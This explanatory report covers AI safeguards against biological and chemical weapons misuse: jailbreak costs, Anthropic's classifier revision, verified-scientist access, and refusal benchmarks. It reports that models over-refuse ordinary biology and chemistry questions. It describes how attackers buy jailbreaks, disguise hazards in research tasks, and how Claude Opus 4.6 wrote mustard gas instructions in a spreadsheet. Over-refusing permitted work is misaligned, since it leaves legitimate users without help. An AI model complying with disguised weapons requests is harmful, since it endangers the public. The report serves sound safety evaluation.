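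Jailbreaks also spread. An expert may need seven hours to find one, but the next person can copy it in minutes. This has already affected AISI's figures, since the ten-minute result came from a weakness that someone else had made public. A time measured before launch is therefore best understood as how long the first attacker would need. After that, the protection depends on how soon the company learns of the jailbreak and fixes the weakness, which is why Clymer and colleagues let their red team search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them, as an attacker would.

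Automation makes expert time a less reliable measure of how hard a safeguard is to defeat. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a program exists, an attacker may need computing time and money more than skill.

FAR.AI, which also tested ChatGPT agent, has therefore begun to measure the effort needed to defeat a safeguard in dollars. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in the same search,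 so it puts the cost for those two above $14,200.

GPT-5.6 withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, although AISI had found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in each round of testing before the model's launch. Both results can be right because FAR.AI used known techniques on the finished product, while AISI had experts, inside information and earlier versions. FAR.AI describes its test as a floor on what attackers can do, and AISI's results show how much more an expert may achieve. For someone with little skill and a few hundred dollars, the four models' safeguards differ greatly in strength, but such a person can choose the model with the weakest ones.

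Developers can automate the search too. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It can fix the weaknesses it finds before attackers discover them, but an attacker needs only one serious weakness that OpenAI missed.

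## Narrowing Fable 5's biology filter and admitting verified scientists

Fable 5's broad biology filter mostly hindered people with ordinary questions. Anthropic has since tried to reduce this problem by retraining the filter to block less and by loosening the safeguards for scientists it has vetted.

### Ordinary users in June

People who asked Fable 5 to interpret a blood test, explain a symptom or help with coursework were likely to get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. According to the news aggregator Feedbagel, The Verge reported that Fable would not answer biology questions that a high-school student could. Anthropic told The Verge that the safeguards were "overly conservative" and blocked most queries related to biology work.

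This was probably a minor annoyance for someone asking about a symptom, because Opus 4.8 could answer the question too. Laboratory scientists lost more, since they had the most use for the stronger model. Anthropic had also promoted it to them, claiming a big lead in drug discovery and scientific research at the launch, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

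### The August revision

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the filter with a narrower one. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. With that detail, the classifier might now distinguish a student's question about how influenza enters a cell from a request for help altering the virus. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes, produced new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful content and dual-use research.

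Anthropic expected the change to help most with everyday health questions and with learning biology. Doctors and nurses would also get more help from Fable 5 with clinical tasks.

### The safety margin

Anthropic places biology requests on a spectrum from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use research near the harmful end. The filter is meant to block harmful and dual-use requests. As a safety margin, it also blocks requests just outside the dual-use range, although Anthropic considers them very likely benign.

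With a wide margin, the filter may still block dangerous work that an attacker disguises as ordinary research. At launch, the margin covered most harmless biology. In August, Anthropic narrowed it by moving the filter's boundary towards the dual-use area.

Moving the boundary of an unchanged classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless requests also makes it miss more dangerous ones. Retraining can avoid this tradeoff by teaching the classifier to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately. In the invented example below, a classifier scores 1,000 harmless requests and ten dangerous ones from 0 to 100 for danger.

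| Classifier | Blocks scores above | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Original, boundary moved | 60 | 60 | 2 |
| Retrained | 20 | 60 | 0 |

Both changes cut blocked harmless requests by 85%, and users would notice no difference between them. Only the last column shows which change made the service less safe.

Anthropic reports, from its own measurements, that its revision reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. It published no figure for the harmful requests that the new filter misses and no results from attempts to jailbreak it. Anthropic says the classifier has become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, which would make the revision resemble the last row more than the middle one, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the 85% figure.

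The figure also counts all biology fallbacks, including those that Anthropic wanted. If the new filter still catches nearly all the dual-use requests, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks involved material that Anthropic is now willing to allow. Otherwise, part of the drop comes from requests that the new filter should have blocked. Anthropic could show which is true by running the same disguised requests against both versions and publishing the two miss rates.

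### What remains blocked

Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, a weaker model. Most drug projects involve at least one of these subjects. For example, a team might design a molecule that attaches to a protein involved in a disease, then need to find out whether the molecule is poisonous. A doctor could use Fable 5 to interpret a patient's results, but a chemist developing a treatment had to use Opus 5 for much of the work.

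Fable's safeguards affect scientists in some fields much more than in others. On a general test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. But Anthropic lists no Fable score on a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common starting point for a drug. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on that test, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards switched off. Judging by this one test, a protein designer would gain nearly as much from looser safeguards on Opus 5.5 as from access to Mythos.

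### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Under the plan it adopted in May 2025, Anthropic already made exceptions for some users, whose model output the classifiers did not restrict. The Life Sciences Verification Program lets scientists apply for such exceptions.

The programme for verified scientists opened slowly. In late August 2026, researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus-class models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026). The company was setting up the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. It also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, which gave them more use of Claude but did not lift the restrictions. The programme was still by invitation only in early September, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. By November, life scientists could apply for access to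 Mythos 5.2.

The programme is for life science professionals, and Anthropic describes the users of Mythos 5.2 as vetted organisations. It does not explain on the model's product page how it vets them or why it might reject an applicant. OpenAI limits customers of its own scheme to research that their institutions have authorised and that they described in their applications.

Participants in the programme can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards for biology, though some safeguards remain. Access to Mythos for another purpose does not include these looser safeguards, because Anthropic kept its restrictions on dual-use biology in Mythos 5.1 and offered the programme separately.

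By default, Anthropic still keeps conversations with Mythos models for 30 days. This is awkward for a drug company whose questions may reveal an unpatented molecule. Anthropic is developing an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would automatically monitor conversations while they stay on the customer's own systems. Until it is ready, some cybersecurity customers may keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic stores nothing, but this exemption does not cover life scientists.

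A scientist whose work keeps triggering the filter may also worry about losing their account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, but Anthropic can still limit or close an account if it suspects one.

### How verification can fail

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 gives some idea of the possible misuse the programme has to guard against. In 30 days of activity, the company found about 35 distinct, potentially concerning research efforts, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The five cases the company described in detail took place between late 2025 and mid-2026, before the programme opened to applicants, so they are not evidence that the programme's checks have failed.

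Some scientists hide who and where they are. One researcher in a region where Anthropic does not offer Claude connected through computers in the United States and used an automatically generated account, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. A verified account would be more useful to such a person than an ordinary one because its filters are looser, which also makes it more attractive to steal or buy.

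In another case, requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. Anthropic would learn little about the platform's individual users by verifying the platform itself.

An employee of an approved laboratory who wants to misuse the model doesn't need to steal an account, because they already have one and a credible reason to ask about viruses. Monitoring is the main protection against such insiders, but it works less well on verified accounts, because a series of detailed virology questions that would be suspicious from an unknown user is routine in a virology laboratory.

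Identity checks are least useful against state-backed laboratories, which can employ real scientists with real publications. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic caught state-backed research groups as well as individual scientists. After Claude refused to help with the chikungunya grant application, the user, who was affiliated with a military research institute, tried to reach less restricted models through services that hide a computer's location. Anthropic would have to judge the purpose of such a laboratory's research, and an accurate name and address would help little with that.

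Stricter vetting reduces these risks but makes access more unequal. A large drug company has institutional backing and lawyers to complete an application, while a small laboratory may have neither. Nationality can also affect access. After the export controls in June, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations with the US government's approval.

Divergence Labs used Claude to generate about 35,000 molecular designs in a month for a possible food allergy treatment, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs*. Molecular design is one of the subjects on which Fable falls back. The example shows how valuable the restricted work can be, but it doesn't prove that the company had privileged access, because it may have used an Opus model with narrower filters.

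Anthropic would also be deciding which other drug developers may use its best model for biology while planning drug programmes of its own. It intends to run early-stage programmes in areas that traditional companies consider unprofitable, and it has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. There is no evidence that Anthropic has favoured itself, but published criteria for access would make favouritism easier to detect.

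Gounder (2026), a physician, points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked the five cases voluntarily and that no legal safeguards exist against this kind of misuse. Gounder was writing about blocking users, but the point applies equally to admitting them.

### The dispute over blocking legitimate biology

An anonymous biologist made the most detailed case against the June filter in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest essay written while the export controls were in force. The biologist feared that Anthropic's warnings would lead governments to require similar filters on every model. People everywhere could then lose AI help with health problems and undergraduate courses, and the development of AI for laboratory science might stop.

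The essay's main argument is that anyone who wants special restrictions on AI should first show, with more than a vivid scenario, that AI's balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad. The biologist's reasons are that all technology is dual use and that companies generally build products to satisfy customers. The United States once listed cryptography as a munition and imposed controls that the biologist calls draconian.

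The biologist also argues that Anthropic misunderstands what limits progress in biology. Dario Amodei had written that AI could take over parts of drug testing, for example by choosing doses more accurately. The biologist replies that a late-stage trial can cost $100 million, so companies have probably optimised the dose already. In the biologist's view, progress depends on slow experiments with living systems, and no AI, however intelligent, could find the best drug among the 10^60 possible small molecules by reasoning alone.

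Anthropic's August announcement does not name the essay but addresses many of the same points. The company said it knew the filter would frustrate legitimate users, but that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. As evidence that dangerous users exist, it cited the 2026 threat assessment by US intelligence agencies, which judged that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

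The biologist was largely right about health questions and coursework, as Anthropic effectively conceded when it revised the filter in August. Anthropic's defence of the June filter is reasonable for a temporary measure, but it would be a poor argument for requiring the same filter by law.

The argument from slow experiments has two weaknesses. Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, agrees that the final test in biology will remain laboratory work for a while, Business Standard reports. But if experiments limit what a model can contribute to a weapon, they also limit what it can contribute to a medicine, so blocking it hinders drug research less than the biologist fears. Experiments also hold back a novice without a laboratory more than a state programme, which already has the buildings and staff.

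The burden of proof is harder to settle. Anthropic's evidence of uplift comes mostly from its own small exercises, and the biologist is entitled to ask for more. But the most convincing evidence would be a successful attack, so precautions that had to wait for proof would come too late for the worst cases. Precautions based on uncertain evidence are easier to defend when they are narrow and honest scientists can be exempted from them. By that standard, the August filter is much better than the June one, and the programme's value depends on how many legitimate biologists Anthropic admits.

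## Independent tests of what models refuse in biology

In 2026, two groups outside the large developers published tests of many companies' models on the same harmful and harmless requests. The groups are SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation in Massachusetts, and LatchBio, a company that tests how well AI models do biology.

### Why one refusal rate says little

Suppose testers send 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to two models, A and B, with these invented results:

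| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | A: 95, B: 50 | A: 5, B: 50 |
| 100 harmless requests | A: 5, B: 50 | A: 95, B: 50 |

Both models refuse 100 of the 200 requests, a refusal rate of 50%. But A makes ten mistakes and B makes 100, which is no better than chance. Counting only refusals of harmful requests doesn't solve the problem, because a model that refused everything would score 100%.

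Youden's J is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. Model A scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Model B scores 0, as does a model that refuses everything.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of index to compare 19 models on requests about protein design. The live results page (Applied Scientific Intelligence, *RefusalBench*) lists nine models that refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests. These nine refuse between 3% (xAI's Grok 4.20) and 91% (Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6) of harmless requests. Kimi K2.6 refuses more than any other model on the page, but its index is 0.09, compared with 0.97 for Grok 4.20.

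The index gives equal weight to refusing a student's question and answering one about weapons. Few developers would accept that weighting, so it is better to look at the two rates separately.

### How BioTIER grades risk

SecureBio released its test in July 2026. According to Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, 15 specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions by hand, and each question had to pass three rounds of expert review. The questions fall into three groups:

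- **Catastrophe avoidance** (249 questions) covers the small part of biology that could help someone cause a catastrophe. SecureBio thinks models should refuse these questions from all ordinary users.
- **Dual-use research** (149 questions) covers legitimate work with notable potential for misuse. Models should refuse the general public but may answer verified scientists.
- **Related biology** (144 questions) covers harmless subjects. It includes 60 questions that touch on risky areas but ask only for general or widely known information. Models should answer everyone.

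The researchers tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July, asking each question ten times. They recorded a refusal if a company's service reported a block. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. An answer with warnings counted as an answer, but general remarks in place of the requested detail counted as a refusal.

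Judging the content of a model's response is a more reliable way to identify refusals than searching for stock phrases. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of 32 models, found that a search for phrases such as "I cannot" missed 41 of 94 refusals in a sample that people had checked.

BioTIER's graders did not judge whether answers were correct, so a model that gives a useless answer to a dangerous question gets the same mark as one that gives working instructions. The questions are also single, plain requests in English, without jailbreaks. A model can therefore do very well on BioTIER and still answer dangerous questions from a persistent attacker, such as the UK AI Security Institute's experts.

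### The spread between models

Refusal rates on the 398 questions in the first two groups ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight versions of Anthropic's larger models refused more than 90%, but its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 73.4%, and models from the French company Mistral refused about 10%. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half.

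Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The main exceptions were Anthropic's strictest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%.

Sonnet 4.6 refused about 34 of the 144 harmless questions on average. Marshall and colleagues find such wrongful refusals less worrying than they look, because the refused questions were mostly close to the boundary with dangerous knowledge. But the 60 harmless questions near that boundary include ordinary medical ones, such as how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection. If all the questions Sonnet 4.6 refused were among those 60, it refused more than half of them.

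SecureBio's view of risk also affects the ranking. A developer might reasonably decide to answer the public's questions about dual-use research. A model that refused every question in the most dangerous group and answered every dual-use question would score 62.6% (249 of 398) and rank below GPT-5, even though it did what its developer wanted. A score of 5.6% is easier to interpret, because even if all those refusals fell in the most dangerous group, the model answered more than 90% of that group's questions.

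Nearly all the models also share a gap that the overall scores don't show. Most of them answered every question on one theme in the most dangerous group, and that theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the wrong answers from the four strictest models. SecureBio reported the gap but did not name the theme.

An attacker can also choose between models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky questions, and adding the other 51 models raised the total only to 388. Marshall and colleagues conclude that one company's strict refusals provide incomplete protection while permissive models of similar ability are available. The loss of protection depends on whether the permissive model's answers are good enough to help an attacker, which BioTIER does not test.

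### Refusing more danger without refusing more science

On 2 July, the researchers repeated the test on four models with the same questions and grading.

| Model | Risky questions refused, first run | Risky questions refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 28 percentage points more of the risky questions in the second run than in the first, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two points. Google's service blocked none of the refused questions in the first run and nearly all of them in the second, so Google had probably added a filter in between.

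Google's result is good evidence that a developer can block more dangerous requests without blocking more harmless ones. It compares the same model before and after a change, so differences between companies cannot explain it. But Gemini started with a low refusal rate, and at that level a filter can catch many plainly dangerous questions. The eight models that refused more than 90% of the risky questions all refused at least a tenth of the harmless ones. The result does not show that a developer can raise refusals of risky questions from 90% to 99% without refusing a similar share of harmless ones.

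BioTIER's harmless questions are also mostly short and conceptual, so a filter could let nearly all of them through and still block much of what a virologist asks in a day's work.

### BioSecBench-Refusal and hidden hazards

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which LatchBio produced with the firm American Wetware, comes closer to a scientist's daily work by giving a model research tasks to carry out with data files and software. Fourteen experts wrote 107 tasks and labelled each by field, type of request and biosafety level (the laboratory containment it would need). The 61 routine tasks come from published studies. The 46 "red-team" tasks are fictional projects that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard, sometimes in a data file rather than in the written request.

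In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software through which a model uses tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks. LatchBio reports that nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. The services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all showed this tendency, so they would score below zero on Youden's index.

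The two refusal rates were also strongly correlated across models (0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation). So the models differed mainly in overall caution, and the more cautious ones were not much better at identifying the hazards.

LatchBio attributes the results to safeguards that respond to particular words. Routine tasks often contained terms such as "pathogen", while the experts had kept obvious warning signs out of the red-team tasks. Most refusals came from filters. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model refused only another 4%.

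The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters, because the experts removed the warning signs from only one set of tasks. RefusalBench keeps the wording of each task almost the same but changes the protein from a harmless human one to one from a dangerous organism. Models refused more often as the risk rose. Together with BioTIER, this suggests that many safeguards respond to danger when the user names it but often miss it when the user hides it. That is still a serious weakness, because people with bad intentions have good reason to hide them.

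Models do refuse some disguised requests. One task in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' biological abilities, concealed its purpose, which was to evade the screening of DNA orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time, but a single task does not show how often they would refuse other disguised requests.

Outside testers see a company's service as a whole. LatchBio could distinguish a filter's block from a refusal by the model, but could not tell whether the filter had checked the request, the answer or the model's internal activations. When a filter blocks a request before the model starts, the test also cannot show how the model would have responded. Neither LatchBio's test nor SecureBio's measures whether a company would later have noticed the account and banned it.

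LatchBio also tested the models' own judgement by asking them only to decide whether a task should be accepted. GPT-5.5 and Grok rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the 46 red-team tasks, compared with 13% when they had to do the work, a gain of at most three tasks. GPT-5.5 also seems to have become more suspicious of legitimate work, because with one harness the model itself rejected 20% of the routine tasks. The evidence that more reasoning helps is therefore weak.

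A task from a published study can still be dual-use, and Anthropic deliberately keeps its most capable public model from helping with dual-use biology. LatchBio counts such refusals as mistakes, although Anthropic intends them. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware has described daily "frustration" in using frontier AI for bioengineering.

Both groups also have financial ties to the subject. LatchBio offers audits and red-teaming of AI models, according to its *Latch Biosecurity*. Several AI firms helped pay for BioTIER's development, though Marshall and colleagues say the funders had no part in the questions, the analysis or the writing.

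### Openly available classifiers

In August 2026, LatchBio tested one kind of safeguard by itself. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports how six classifiers that anyone can download handled 33 of the red-team tasks and 40 routine ones. LatchBio ran each task three times and used the majority result. It gives both rates for four of the classifiers:

| Classifier | Red-team tasks caught | Routine tasks blocked |
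|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, strictest setting | 24% | More than half |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Shieldstral, a classifier that Mistral had released a few days before the test, got at most 40 of the 73 tasks right at any setting, no better than a classifier that blocked nothing. On average, it gave the routine tasks higher danger scores than the red-team ones.

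Llama Guard 4 caught the most hazards, but often for the wrong reason. It applied its weapons label to red-team tasks only three times and caught the others mainly as misuse of a tool for running code. It also applied the weapons label 34 times to legitimate research. Several classifiers seemed to react to the names of diseases. Four of the six classifiers blocked work on a diagnostic test for Ebola, and Qwen3Guard classed a project to control malaria through mosquitoes as sexual content.

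The article's title overstates what the test can show. LatchBio tested only the check on incoming requests, which a developer would normally combine with training the model to refuse and checking its answers. Most of the six classifiers screen for harmful content in general, and only two could take written instructions about biosecurity. LatchBio also pasted long genetic sequences into the requests, which sometimes made one classifier, WildGuard, repeat meaningless text instead of giving a verdict.

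The results are therefore weak evidence about filters that a large company has trained specifically for biology. They are more relevant to a small developer who might download a general classifier and assume it covers biological weapons.

### How quickly the results age

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became noticeably less strict between SecureBio's two runs, although their names had not changed. A later xAI model, Grok 4.6, became stricter. LatchBio found that the version available around the end of August did much better than the versions it had tested earlier. It was the only model LatchBio had tested that refused more than half of the red-team tasks and also answered more than half of the routine ones.

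Nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself, which judged what an experiment was meant to produce. For example, it helped with neutralising a toxin but refused to redesign one. This is better evidence than the earlier experiment provided that a model can use its own reasoning to distinguish hidden hazards from legitimate work.

BioTIER's July results also leave out newer open-weight models. The best open-weight model tested then refused 47.1% of the risky questions. In November, Reflection AI introduced its first open-weight model, Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These are the developer's own averages over several kinds of harm, so they do not show how Beam would score on BioTIER.

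SecureBio now keeps a public tracker of BioTIER scores and updates it as new models appear, according to its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. A higher score may not always mean a better safeguard, because developers can request the questions and could train their models on them. SecureBio has held some questions back to detect this.

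## DualChem and safeguards in chemistry

SecureBio and LatchBio tested refusals only in biology, but developers usually use the same safeguards for chemistry. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds cover both chemical and biological weapons, its classifiers screen for both, and OpenAI gives the two fields a single rating. In October 2026 the American company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of how models handle chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. DualChem and a few other recent tests give some evidence on whether safeguards designed mainly around biology suit chemistry.

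### Where a chemistry filter can draw the line

A chemical does not multiply after its release, so an attacker has to make and disperse enough of it to cause harm. A chemistry classifier can therefore be lenient on questions about how a poison affects the body and strict on questions about making it in quantity or dispersing it. A student who learns how nerve agents paralyse muscles is hardly any closer to having one. The worst chemical attack would also do less harm than a pandemic, so a developer can reasonably let a few more harmful requests through in order to block fewer students.

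Some chemicals, however, kill in tiny doses, and a murderer with one target needs only a small amount. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay by a chemist interested in AI testing, adds that some compounds nobody thinks of as weapons could do far more harm if someone greatly scaled up their production or release.

Chemistry also has official lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, sorts chemical weapons and their ingredients into three schedules, partly by how much legitimate use each chemical has. Many countries require licenses to export the ingredients. A developer can use these rules to decide what its filter blocks. Anthropic partly did this in 2025 with a classifier that allowed high-school chemistry and blocked help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

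Controls on sales give some protection when the filter fails, because an attacker with good instructions still needs ingredients. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of AI systems that do research, recommends screening by suppliers of materials and synthesis services. Governments often already require checks for scheduled chemicals, but in 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found no law requiring them for made-to-order DNA.

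But a filter cannot rely on the schedules alone. The treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including those that no schedule names. Chlorine was a weapon in the First World War and is on none of them, since waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. A classifier can recognise a name, but it has to guess the intention. These invented requests show where that becomes difficult:

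| Request | Sensible response | Difficulty for a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A student asks why a treaty bans nerve agents | Answer | The question contains alarming words |
| Someone asks how to buy a scheduled chemical without a licence | Block | Little, because hardly anyone has an honest reason to ask |
| An engineer at a plastics factory asks about storing phosgene safely | Answer | Phosgene is on a schedule and was also a weapon in the First World War |
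| A chemist asks how to produce more of an unlisted compound | Depends on the compound and its use | No list helps, and factories ask this every day |

The last two rows come from the overlap between dangerous chemistry and ordinary industry. Quantity is one of the best signs of danger, but industrial chemists routinely ask about it. A filter as broad as Fable 5's original biology filter would hinder people who make plastics, pesticides and medicines.

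Some models have already refused harmless chemistry requests. An Anthropic restriction on discussing any chemical method of recycling plastic partly prompted *Forbidden Science* (2025), a study of refusals. In *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o refused half of a set of questions about laboratory safety and 49.5% of the questions about crystal symmetry. The crystal questions pose no obvious danger, so caution about weapons may not explain all of these refusals.

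Fable 5's filter seems to affect biology much more than ordinary chemistry. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) includes eight chemistry tasks, one of them on biologics, which are medicines made of large biological molecules such as proteins. Fable 5's refusals were overwhelmingly on the biologics task. This is good news for chemists who work with small molecules, but it doesn't show how well the filter catches dangerous chemistry.

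### The 2022 experiment and what followed

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI model built to design medicines could propose toxic molecules instead. They did not make any of the molecules.

Language models have since widened the concern from designing molecules to making them. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) lists unsafe advice on procedures and help with making regulated chemicals among the risks. It also warns that a chatbot's general safety score cannot replace tests in chemistry. *ChemSafetyBench* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this kind, has more than 30,000 samples covering the properties of chemicals, the legality of their uses and their synthesis.

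General models have also become much better at the reasoning used in drug design. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes a test with 99 problems from published research, many of which involve predicting how related compounds will behave. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, earned 58.2% of the credit, and GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% in November. Drug designers need this ability, so developers can't simply remove it.

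Most developers that publish chemistry results use WMDP-Chem, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that human experts scored 43.3%. Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, scored 53.2%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores from 58.6% to 78.2% for the models it compares. These scores are weak evidence of danger, because the test's makers left out the most sensitive information and a model can pick the right answer without being able to guide someone through an experiment.

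The chemist's essay makes a related criticism of tests built around a list of dangerous substances. Knowing that a compound is toxic is very different from working out why a reaction failed or helping someone make more of the compound. Tests should therefore measure what a model enables a person to do.

### What DualChem tested

DualChem comes closer to this. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions and that reviewers with doctorates checked them. The questions cover work such as designing, making and purifying molecules. They are realistic and ambiguous, so the same answer could help a graduate student or someone planning harm.

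Scale developed the test with the US government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI and other government specialists advised on the scope and categories of the questions. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

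Scale tested more than 30 models. On average they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also gave questions to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one.

That is a 50% gain, which is substantial for people who already know some chemistry. The effect was larger in *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), the February study of novices working at a computer, who were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without. The chemistry graduates started with more knowledge and did different tasks, so the two figures don't show that models help more in biology. Neither study tested laboratory work.

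### Models that notice the risk and answer anyway

The models often identified a question as dual-use but in most cases still gave a substantive answer. Across the models, Sehwag found only a weak connection between identifying the risk and refusing.

Answering most of these questions isn't necessarily wrong, since every question in the test has a legitimate use, but it matters which ones the models refuse. Sehwag told FedScoop that she would have expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer more in the opposite case, but the results did not show this pattern.

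The models were also poor at judging the severity of dual-use scenarios, and their ratings agreed only weakly with those of experts.

This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on the model's own judgement. Suppose a model receives 100 chemistry questions, and experts think 20 are too dangerous to answer. The model marks 80 as dual-use, including all 20 dangerous ones. If the company lets the model decide which questions to answer, the model may answer most of the 20. If software blocks every question the model marks, it blocks all 20, but also 60 that the model should have answered.

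The company could instead block only the 20 questions that the model rates as most severe. But if those ratings had no relation to the experts' views, this would block about five of the dangerous questions and 15 others. DualChem found a weak relation, so the real result would be somewhat better. Training the model to notice more dual-use questions would not help, because it already marks too many.

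Trained refusals and OpenAI's safe-completion training, in which a model decides how much detail is safe, both depend directly on this kind of judgement. A separate classifier makes the decision instead of the model, but it still has to learn which requests are too dangerous. Language models write most of the training examples for Anthropic's classifiers, so the classifiers may learn any mistakes those models make about severity unless the written rules are precise and experts check the examples.

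The weakness may not be permanent. DualChem tested many models at a single point in time, and a developer could train a later model on experts' judgements of chemical risk. In LatchBio's biology test, Grok 4.6 did much better than earlier models by considering what an experiment was meant to produce.

### How developers and outsiders test chemical safeguards

Some of the best published evidence on a chemical safeguard is among the oldest, dating from early 2025, when Anthropic ran an automated test and a public contest on its first Constitutional Classifiers. Both concerned chemical weapons. Anthropic's tests of its newer classifiers combined four kinds of weapon, so the overall results don't show how well the classifiers worked against chemical weapons. OpenAI mainly tests its safeguards in biology.

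A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation can also comply with them when it uses a computer. In Anthropic's pilot tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model helped with a chemical weapon while working in a spreadsheet, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*. Anthropic found that some kinds of misuse seen in these tests were absent or much rarer in text conversations. A developer that tests chemical safeguards only in chat could therefore miss these failures.

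Among outside testers, the security company Gray Swan publishes separate chemical and biological results. For Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, it attacked 54 models with jailbreaks, some in a single message and others over several exchanges. These are the chances that one attempt succeeds against three models released in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
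| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A persistent attacker can still get an answer even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of at least one success in chemistry against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and the company might ban the account first. But iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that both kinds of safeguard weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests.

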